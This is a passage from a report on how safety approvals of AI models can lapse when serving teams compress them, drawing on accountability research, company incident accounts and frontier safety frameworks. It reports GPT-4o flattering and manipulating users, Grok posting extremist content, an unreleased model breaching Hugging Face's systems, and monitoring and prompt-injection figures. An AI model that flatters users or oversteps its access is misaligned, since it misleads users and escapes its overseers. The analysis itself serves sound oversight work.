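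The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980): so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) extended the idea to software, which groups of people usually build, often from parts that others made. It described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and companies' claim to own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applied these barriers to machine learning. A serving team that attributes every drop of a few points in a model's score to noise is doing something similar to treating bugs as inevitable.

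When nobody retests a compressed model, this is mainly a problem of many hands. The model's weights stay fixed after engineers round them, so anyone with access can test it before release. Matthias's hardest cases are machines that keep learning while in use, so earlier test results may no longer apply to them.

The executives who approved the 16-bit model accepted a measured rate of refusal, and a retest would have shown whether the 4-bit build still met it. They never had a guarantee against any particular error. A defender of Matthias could object that no test predicts what a neural network will do with every new request, and Matthias himself says that good average performance does not rule out a particular error. This objection matters if a build gives one unusual answer that no reasonable test would have caught.

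According to Matthias, a manual tells the operator what to expect from a machine, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the result. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A language model's closest equivalent to a manual is its system card, and the card in the example describes the 16-bit model. A hospital that relied on it would be using the manual for a different model, which is a reason to leave more of the responsibility with the developer.

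### Treating harm as someone else's part of the system

The many-hands problem explains why blame is hard to assign after harm occurs. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) examines how people who work on AI see their own responsibility beforehand. Its 27 interviewees included machine-learning engineers, research scientists, systems integrators and project managers. Among them were employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, as well as four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that someone outside their own team should deal with it.

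Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also gives engineers a respectable professional reason not to look beyond their own part. When asked about worrying uses of his work, a researcher who had developed a general method for optimizing machine-learning models could think of none beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations said his audience cared more about performance numbers than about what the translations meant. He thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for it, and he also didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used to build it.

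Someone who writes a quantization tool is in much the same position as that researcher, and a serving engineer who uses the tool is like the translation engineer. Both can do careful work and measure it honestly without ever checking whether the model's refusals have changed.

Other obstacles were more mundane. One interviewee had no working hours set aside for responsible AI because nobody above him had asked for it. A user-experience researcher thought it would help if someone who talked to customers filled in the ethics assessment, but that task was assigned to engineers. Several teams gave such paperwork to contractors.

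The same people did consider how their work might be used when something outside their engineering role prompted them to. Some worried about their company's reputation, or had friends who asked whether their work helped drones kill people. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection tool into one for identifying people. This suggests that engineers have concerns but little reason, within the job, to act on them.

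Widder and Nafus conducted 27 interviews and found some of the interviewees through existing contacts, so their study cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and none of the examples involves compressing a language model. This evidence is better for understanding how people come to see a safety check as another team's job than for estimating how often companies skip one.

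Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. Engineers may still divide the work as if a model had separate parts, but its refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, so an engineer who rounds those weights to compress the model is also altering the safety team's work.

### What each company can see

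People know even less about one another's work when they are at different companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a company can see its accountability horizon. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but may know nothing about anyone further along the chain. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the developer may never hear of a clinic that uses the outside host's copy, and the clinic may not know that the host compressed the model.

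Cobbe and colleagues argue that this undermines risk assessment. Judging a risk properly requires knowing how a system was made and how people will use it. Providers tend to know how it was made and customers how it will be used, so often nobody knows enough about both. Updates make this harder because customers may not notice them or be able to reassess the model afterwards. Customers also have little bargaining power. A provider with many customers can reserve the right to change its service at will and disclaim responsibility for the results of its use. The hospital could ask for notice before the service moves its model to 4 bits, but the developer has little commercial need to agree.

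This argument is conceptual and mostly concerns models that providers run on their own computers. It applies better to the hospital than to the outside host, which has the weights and can test them freely. But the host lacks the developer's test sets and has no commercial reason to build its own.

Changes that don't alter a model's weights can also be hidden from other teams. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each company in a chain can add its own system prompt but see only what it added, even though the combined instructions can change the model's behaviour considerably.

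*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem for regulators. It uses the term "accountability fragmentation" and explains why a business that uses AI may not know about a risk its suppliers created. A supplier may withhold the information, usually for commercial reasons, or may not know about the risk either. The risk may also come from a combination of changes and appear only in use, which might happen with the hospital's fine-tuning and the service's 4-bit compression. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business primarily responsible but also hold suppliers to account according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

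*No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that defeat accountability into nine categories. It distinguishes the dilution of responsibility among teams and management levels inside one organization from gaps between organizations. This distinction is useful because a company can reorganize its own teams but has to negotiate with outsiders.

Knowing who supplies whom would help with the gaps between organizations. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues used software to extract relationships between about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 public documents for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Such a map can show that a host offers a developer's model, but it would rarely show which file the host runs or at how many bits, because press releases and news stories seldom give those details.

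### How a retest goes missing

A developer can skip a retest without anyone deciding to, partly because its teams track different metrics. If the model refuses less often once the 4-bit build goes live, neither team's metrics will show it, because the serving team doesn't track refusals and the safety team last measured them on the 16-bit model.

People also tend to remember an approval by the model's name, which can stay the same even when the model changes a lot. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. In the example, an engineer who looks up the 4-bit build in a list of approved models will find its name there and may reasonably assume that the build is approved.

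The safety team can only test builds it knows about. An engineer who replaces a model file would think to warn the colleagues who would have to deal with an outage, but nothing about the task would remind the engineer to tell the safety team, particularly if the engineer sees compression as maintenance.

Delaying a release for safety tests also costs money. Suppose the service runs 100 copies of the model, which takes 300 chips at 16 bits and 100 at 4 bits. If a chip costs $2 an hour, holding back the 4-bit build for a week of tests costs about $67,000 in extra chip time. The manager who approves the delay can see that figure, but nobody can estimate a comparable one for a harm that may never happen. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees feared that raising ethics with customers would slow down sales, and one said that, given their company's focus on growth, ethical AI was "not really a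 big concern at this point".

Finally, safety staff who do hear about the change may be unable to stop it. If a launch needs their approval but the serving team decides what runs afterwards, they can only ask that team to stop. Widder and Nafus found much uncertainty about who had authority over such questions. One interviewee felt he would overstep his role by answering the parts of an ethics assessment that dealt with the wider product. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

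These causes reinforce one another. An engineer who believes a modified model is still approved because it has the same name sees no reason to notify anyone, and a safety team that hears about no changes has no reason to ask for more authority. A written list of changes that require a retest could help prevent this, but only if following it is mandatory.

### Who could have prevented the harm

Avoiding a responsibility gap requires one party to have the knowledge, authority and duty to prevent the harm. It also helps if that party has to answer for the result. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both knowledge and control. A party that has the duty and must answer for the result has a reason to use its knowledge and authority. The table applies these four conditions to the 70-billion-parameter example.

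| Party | Knew about the change? | Could test the build or hold it back? | Had a duty to check its safety? | Has to answer for lost refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving team | Yes, though not its effect on refusals | Yes | No | No, only for cost, speed and quality |
| Safety team | No | Could test it, but not hold it back | Only before launch | Only for the launch tests |
| Executives who signed off | No, unless someone told them | Yes | In general terms | Yes, at least in name |
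| Hospital group | Knew about its fine-tuning, perhaps not about the 4 bits | Could test the finished build and decline to use it | To its patients, but with no specific duty to repeat safety tests | To its patients |
| Outside host | Yes, for its own compression | Yes | Depends on the licence and the law | To its customers, as far as its terms allow |

No party has a clear yes in every column. The serving team comes closest, lacking only the duty and accountability, which the company could add to its job description. But the team would then be judging its own work while under pressure to ship it. The safety team is more independent but doesn't know about the change and has no power to stop it. Giving it that power would be harder than rewriting a job description, because the people who run the service would lose some of theirs.

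The hospital's ignorance only partly excuses it. It may not know that the service runs its model at 4 bits, but it can send test questions to the finished build and read the answers. If the licence or the law gives the host a duty to test, the host comes closer to negligence than anyone else in the table, because it knows about and controls its own copy.

An engineer on the serving team might say that somebody else would have compressed the model anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because everyone who might have taken the engineer's place could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible. Still, blaming the engineer for the whole outcome would be unfair. The engineer contributed by making a change without asking what else it might affect, but a company that never told its engineers to ask contributed at least as much.

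### What companies have reported about their own failures

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published accounts of changes to live systems that went wrong in 2025. These accounts are the best public evidence of how a faulty change gets past people who might have stopped it, although none involves quantization removing refusals.

#### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT with further training that made the model more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, the results of standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch evaluation specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI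 went ahead.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even three days meant wide exposure. The company later called the release a mistake. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block future launches, and that it would give more weight to testers' impressions.

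The people who approved the update had the duty and the authority to stop it, and they had a vague warning, so this was not strictly a responsibility gap. They trusted numbers that didn't measure the problem. A serving team that relies on quality scores can make the same mistake with a compressed build, and it probably won't have even a tester's doubts to consider.

#### Anthropic's serving faults

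Three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the system drop the most likely next word, partly because two steps of the calculation ran at different numerical precision. Quantization causes related rounding problems, but Anthropic had not compressed the model.

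According to status notices quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more frequent from 29 August. Another affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had problems for 56.5 hours. A week after fixing the Haiku fault, Anthropic added in *Model output quality* (2025) that the fault had also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3.

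Only Anthropic's engineers could see the cause, and their evaluations missed it. User complaints rose on 29 August, but the engineers did not at first connect them with a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers. Anthropic later said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems instead of relying so heavily on earlier checks. In a passage of the postmortem that Willison reproduces, the company also denies a common suspicion among users, stating that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

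One of these faults lasted almost a month even though users could see bad answers and had good reason to complain. If a serving change had instead weakened refusals by a few points, complaints would have been much less likely to reveal it, because users who ask for something harmful and get it have no such reason to complain.

#### xAI's changes to Grok

xAI explained two incidents in statements on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account there without authorization, and Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Users noticed the same day. xAI said the change had bypassed its normal review of prompts. It promised to publish the prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

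In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI traced this to an update to the code around the model, which brought old instructions back into use and made Grok echo extremist posts by other users. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI turned off the account's replies. The company then removed the old code and rebuilt that part of the system.

xAI's reviewers could have caught the May change if it had gone through them. For July, the engineers who updated the surrounding code were best placed to test its effect on Grok's answers. The controls xAI announced in May concerned edits to the prompt, and a rule about such edits would not necessarily cover a code update with the same effect. xAI also said the July fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model, so comparing the model's weights with an approved file would have revealed nothing.

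#### The missing case

The measured losses all come from experiments, and none of these accounts documents a case of quantization removing refusals from a commercial service. Documenting one would require comparing responses to the same requests before and after compression, and showing that users received the version that refused less.

None of these accounts includes such a case, but that is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. A company that skipped the retest has no comparison to publish, and outsiders seldom have both versions to compare. Large commercial models may also lose too few refusals for anyone to notice.

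### Whether executives already answer for every release

One objection is that companies have no internal gap in responsibility, because the executives who approve a model answer for whatever the company serves under its name. If the 4-bit build does harm, the public and the courts know whom to hold responsible, whichever team forgot to test it.

Thompson argues that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee a particular mistake doesn't excuse an executive if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when employees have strong incentives to finish quickly and safety work slows them down. Researchers have now published many examples of compression weakening a model's refusals, so an executive at an AI company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it.

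An executive who first hears about the compressed 4-bit model from a journalist can apologize, pay compensation or resign, but none of that undoes the failure to prevent the harm. Thompson observes that organizations sometimes let people who could not have prevented an outcome "take responsibility" for it without suffering any consequences. Accountability then exists in name only, and the teams below have no more reason to test the next build than the last one. He also notes that people who know about a defect often lack the power to fix it, and that those who could fix it may not know about it, though they usually should.

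His solution is to hold people responsible for how they design the organization as well as for what it does. On this view, the executives in the example are to blame for running a company in which engineers could replace the model without having to tell them, even if they may not be to blame for a particular answer about poison. The objection is therefore right about who is responsible, but those people can't act in time unless somebody has the job of giving them the information they need.

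Thompson admits that this involves more people, though with more precisely defined responsibilities. He wants the people who oversee an organization's design to be both independent and well informed, and he recognizes that the two can conflict. At an AI developer, the people who know most about changes to the serving system probably work alongside the engineers who want to ship those changes.

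## Which changes reopen a safety approval at AI companies

A company can make someone responsible for retesting a model by writing down which changes require a retest, known as re-evaluation triggers. The obvious place to look for them is the company's frontier safety framework, a public document that explains how it tests for extreme dangers and responds to them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The triggers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind depend mostly on a model becoming more capable. Compression rarely makes a model more capable, so a compressed model can lose many of the original model's refusals without clearly meeting any of these triggers.

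### OpenAI's two frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and research that speeds up the improvement of AI. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

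OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. Staff record what the model can do in a Capabilities Report and how well the protections work in a Safeguards Report. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release to outsiders;
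- any system that acts on its own and substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

The framework mentions quantization only in a footnote to the last example. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has found to be below the High threshold, the result will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This exemption applies to models that OpenAI itself makes, so it doesn't cover models modified by a customer or an outside host. It also leaves open what should happen when the original model is above the threshold.

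That omission mattered little in April 2025, when OpenAI had found that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. This had changed by July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in both areas, including Luna, the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A 4-bit build of any of these models would fall outside the exemption, and OpenAI has published no equally explicit rule for it.

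On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The newer document also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

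Under the newer framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. A large drop in refusals could also meet this condition, but only after someone had measured it.

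OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. A reviewer who saw that a 4-bit build was no more capable than its 16-bit original could therefore leave the report unchanged without checking whether the build still refuses harmful requests.

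The passage that best fits a compressed build concerns lighter tests, which OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A 4-bit build could reasonably count as an updated model, and "risk profile" is broader than capability. But OpenAI commits only to running such tests "from time to time". Under the same document, the company also records why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning may no longer hold. If it listed compression among those conditions for a particular model, the serving team would have a firmer, more specific rule to follow.

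### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The group has limited independence because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair and can make decisions without it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) that the framework binds the company to very little. The framework does, however, clearly specify what the group should do if someone brings it a case and who makes the final decision.

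A compressed build may never reach the Safety Advisory Group for review. The group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, but somebody has to ask, and an engineer who sees compression as maintenance may not. Any employee may request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. The serving team could therefore find out what the approval was based on, but the framework doesn't require it to.

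The people who do this work may also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework itself, extending it across training and deployment and making it better reflect the environments in which models operate. It did so because an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems and early signs suggested that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, include no new version, so the April 2025 text still appears to apply.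 A revision that better reflects the operating environment could well cover changes to how a model is served, but OpenAI has not promised that.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from a model's capabilities. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the newest on the company's overview page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less extreme risks.

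Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first outside release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company believes this gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A version that has become less safe without becoming more capable therefore doesn't require another full assessment.

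After a post-training run, the company compares versions to see whether the model has become more capable. It considers where the model came from, its size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Rounding the weights to 4 bits is not training, so the company need not make this comparison afterwards. If engineers made it anyway, they would probably find the same or slightly lower scores and conclude that no new assessment was needed.

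Google DeepMind leaves itself room to do more. It manages risk "as appropriate" on different versions of a model before and after release, and may run light versions of its danger tests to confirm that a model remains below a given level. It is less specific about who decides, saying for example that "the appropriate governance function" may let a small number of trusted testers use a model before a full assessment. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

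Anthropic has used time as well as capability to decide when a model needs a new safety assessment. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the one in METR's list, it made a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. Anthropic has since replaced that version. The time limit works even if nobody notices a change, but a build that went live a week after one assessment could run for almost six months before the next. The assessment was still meant to catch growing capability, so it would not necessarily test whether the model still refused ordinary harmful requests.

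The table applies the OpenAI and Google DeepMind rules to four changes.

| Change | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing a model below the danger threshold | Ordinarily no additional measures | Lighter tests are optional | No new full assessment unless capability rises |
| Compressing a model above it | New review if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Report update if the basis for accepting the risk is materially weaker; lighter tests are optional | No new full assessment unless capability rises |
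| Further post-training by the developer | New review if capability rises unexpectedly | Report update if capabilities materially change and undermine the basis for accepting the risk | Comparison with the earlier version, then a full assessment if both conditions hold |
| Letting customers fine-tune the model | New review if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Report update if the new use undermines the basis for accepting the risk | Not among the conditions for reassessing a later version |

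### Why a less capable model may not need a new test

Triggers based on capability make good sense for models below the thresholds. A model that lacks the knowledge to help a novice make a biological weapon cannot provide that help even if it never refuses, and quantization doesn't add that knowledge.

To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests it with the most capable settings and uses a version that refuses almost nothing, which may have to be a separate variant. If even this version falls below the High threshold, the finding does not depend on refusals, so a 4-bit build that had lost all its refusals would be no more dangerous in this respect than the version OpenAI had already tested. Google DeepMind reasons similarly, treating the risk from a model below the company's capability levels as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed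 to contribute substantially to severe harm.

Repeating every test on every build would also be expensive, because some of OpenAI's deeper evaluations involve outside experts or work in a biology laboratory. If the company repeated them for a compressed version of a weak model, it would probably learn nothing about catastrophic risk and would have less time for models that need attention.

Compression can complicate an approval by making the model cheaper to run. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the 4-bit build needs one chip instead of three, so someone who obtained the weights could make roughly three times as many attempts for the same money. A model's capability in practice depends partly on how much computing power someone can use, and OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. The savings matter most for a model just under a threshold, since cheaper attempts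 are unlikely to make up for missing knowledge in a model far below it.

Fine-tuning and distillation are different because they teach a model something. A model trained on thousands of expert answers about virology may become better at virology. OpenAI's exemption excludes cases where there is reason to believe that capability has risen. Putting all three methods in one footnote makes sense if the only question is whether capability has grown, but it obscures that compression usually affects safety in another way.

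### When the approval depends on refusals

Above a threshold, the model has the dangerous ability, and the company relies on safeguards to prevent its use. OpenAI describes three ways to argue that a model is protected against malicious users. The model may refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusal training. Monitors may catch misuse that the model fails to refuse. Or the company may give access only to people it trusts.

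The Astra card shows that a safety approval can depend heavily on the model's refusals. OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations without the filters and other protections around the model, to make sure the model's own behaviour met its safety bar. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems flag as potentially high risk. Google DeepMind also counts safety fine-tuning among the protections that can make a capable model acceptable.

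Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model had crossed the High threshold in biology and the executives had approved it partly because it refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests. Compressed to 4 bits, it would keep nearly all its knowledge of biology. If it then refused only 94 per cent, one reason for approving it would be weaker, even though it would be no more capable. No check for increased capability can detect this. Even a full repeat of OpenAI's capability tests would miss it, because those tests use a version of the model with its refusals removed.

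OpenAI's framework can fairly be read as covering this case, but its condition for a new review is circular in practice. A significant change in deployment conditions requires a new review if the Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies, and a report based on 98 per cent refusals arguably doesn't apply to a build with 94 per cent. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. But to know that the report no longer applies, someone must already have measured the 4-bit build's refusals, which is the step a trigger is supposed to prompt.

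A better defence is that OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. Suppose a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests and a monitor stops nine out of ten harmful answers. The 16-bit model answers 20 of the requests, and two of those answers reach users. The 4-bit build answers 60, and six reach users. The monitor keeps the number small, but three times as many harmful answers get out when the refusal rate drops only four percentage points, from 98% to 94%. Researchers have measured drops of about that size in some small models at 4 bits. The true figure could be better or worse, because the weakened model's harmful answers may not be the kind the monitor is good at catching.

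Whether six is acceptable depends on the standard the company set. OpenAI chooses a measure and a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but its framework doesn't include those numbers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for leaving it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Without a number, even a serving team that measured a four-point drop would not know whether it had a problem, and neither would anyone outside the company.

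OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next with little new stress-testing. This is reasonable for a filter that runs as a separate program, because compressing the main model doesn't change the filter. It is much less safe for refusals, which depend on the weights that engineers round when they compress the model.

Other safety layers, such as monitoring, can change too. According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A team under pressure to cut costs could monitor fewer conversations or use a smaller monitor. The model's weights and capability would stay the same, but another part of the approval would be weaker. If one team reduced monitoring and another compressed the model in the same month, each could truthfully report that it had left the model's other protections alone.

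#### Harms below the thresholds

Many harmful answers fall outside these frameworks. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't cover instructions for a poison that kills one person, advice that encourages self-harm, or a stereotype in a hospital letter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they have other safety practices for less extreme risks, and OpenAI's system cards include tests for many of them. But those practices don't trigger a reassessment under the frameworks, so a compressed model could lose most of its refusals of ordinary harmful requests and still be well below every threshold at which either company would have to reassess it.

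This limit is reasonable for documents about catastrophes, but it becomes a problem when a company, customer or journalist treats compliance with the framework as evidence that someone has checked the safety of every build.

### What system cards record about the tested build

If a system card identified the tested build precisely, outsiders could at least compare it with the build in use. OpenAI's cards partly identify the build. On 6 August 2026, the company introduced new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while older versions under the same names stayed in use in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, distinguishes them as the July and August versions. The company has continued to publish safety information on later changes, with posts on its news page that include an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and an addendum to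 the Astra card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

A month still doesn't identify a build precisely enough. If a company released a 16-bit and a 4-bit version in August, both would be the August version. The Astra card's section on data and training doesn't give the number of bits per weight either. As the example of Fable and Mythos showed, Anthropic states which set of safeguards it used in each test. This tells readers when the safeguards differ, but two builds with identical safeguards can still store their weights differently.

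OpenAI warns that the scores it publishes at launch are for the model versions it evaluated then. When it compares a new model with older ones, it may use later versions of the older models, whose scores may differ from the originals. The company therefore sometimes retests a changed model so that it can compare it fairly with a new one. But it does this testing for the next launch, and by then the older model could have been running in a changed form for months. A reader who sees a lower score also can't tell whether it was caused by a change in the model, a different grading method or chance.

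Configuration can affect even the original figures. OpenAI had set up its evaluations of Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, incorrectly. It corrected the results nearly three weeks after publishing the card and recorded the correction in a public change log. Customers could use a similar log of changes to the build in use to see when they might need to repeat their own tests.

OpenAI already has tests that would suit a compressed build. It does regression testing, rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure that Astra resists them. Running the same attacks on the approved model and its 4-bit version would show whether compression had made the model easier to manipulate. Even small differences would matter. Astra defended itself against 99.79 per cent of one set of prompt-injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that the model reads. If compression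 lowered that rate by one percentage point, successful attacks would rise from 21 to 121 in every 10,000.

### Who has to retest a compressed build

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks names a person or team who must retest a compressed production build before users get it. Google DeepMind's rules for assessing later versions don't assign that job either. The most specific assignment in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is legal. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the California act and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU code, but the framework doesn't specify which colleague an engineer should notify about a 4-bit build.

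One of OpenAI's security requirements for High models comes closest to a general duty. OpenAI promises a formal process for authorizing, documenting, testing and approving all changes to systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment. Staff must keep full records and be able to restore the previous state, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Read literally, this covers replacing a 16-bit model file with a 4-bit one. But the requirement is meant to protect models from theft and tampering, and OpenAI doesn't specify that the tests must check refusals. A serving team could meet it by showing that the new build runs reliably, answers ordinary questions well and has no new security flaws.

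## Change control for models after approval

OpenAI promises a formal process for changes to its systems, which is an example of change control. Companies that run large computer systems use change control because an engineer who improves one part of a system can easily break another without noticing. For a compressed model, it would require the serving team to declare the new build and would name the person who decides whether the safety approval still holds.

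### The procedure

NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021), from the US government's standards institute, starts with a baseline. This is a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that they can alter only through change control. For a language model, the baseline would be the approved model: its weights and their number of bits, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software. A typical change to a baseline goes through these steps:

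1. An engineer files a request that describes the change and the reason for it.
2. Someone classifies the change by risk, which determines how much review it gets.
3. Qualified staff work out what else the change could affect.
4. They test the changed version before users get it.
5. A person other than the requester approves or rejects it.
6. Engineers release it in stages, to a small share of users first.
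7. They keep the old version ready and roll back to it if something goes wrong.
8. The company keeps a record of the request, the test results and the decision.

Metro State University's *Change Enablement* explains to staff the three types of change in ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services. A standard change is routine and low-risk, follows a documented procedure and is approved in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment, in proportion to the risk, and approval from a designated person or group. An emergency change, such as an urgent security patch, gets a faster assessment and a full review afterwards.

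A compressed model can avoid review if a company classifies compression as a standard change, because every build is then approved before anyone has looked at it. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, NIST's general catalogue of security controls leaves each organization to determine and document which types of change it controls, so a developer could follow the rule exactly and still leave compression off the list.

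NIST has started to adapt its controls to AI. In a discussion draft, NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior" and proposes that impact analysis cover behaviour as well as security and privacy. But the draft is about predictive AI, such as programs that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. The project took the name *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, and its page still lists large language models only as a proposed use case.

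The older guide is stricter about approval. Its best practice is for at least one authorized person, independent of the requester, to examine every change except the types the organization has exempted. For complex or high-impact systems, an organization may require a control board of at least three people. Suppliers can advise the board but not vote. NIST also wants staff to analyse the impact again after the change, in case it had unanticipated effects.

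### Rules from medicine, aviation and banking

#### Medical devices

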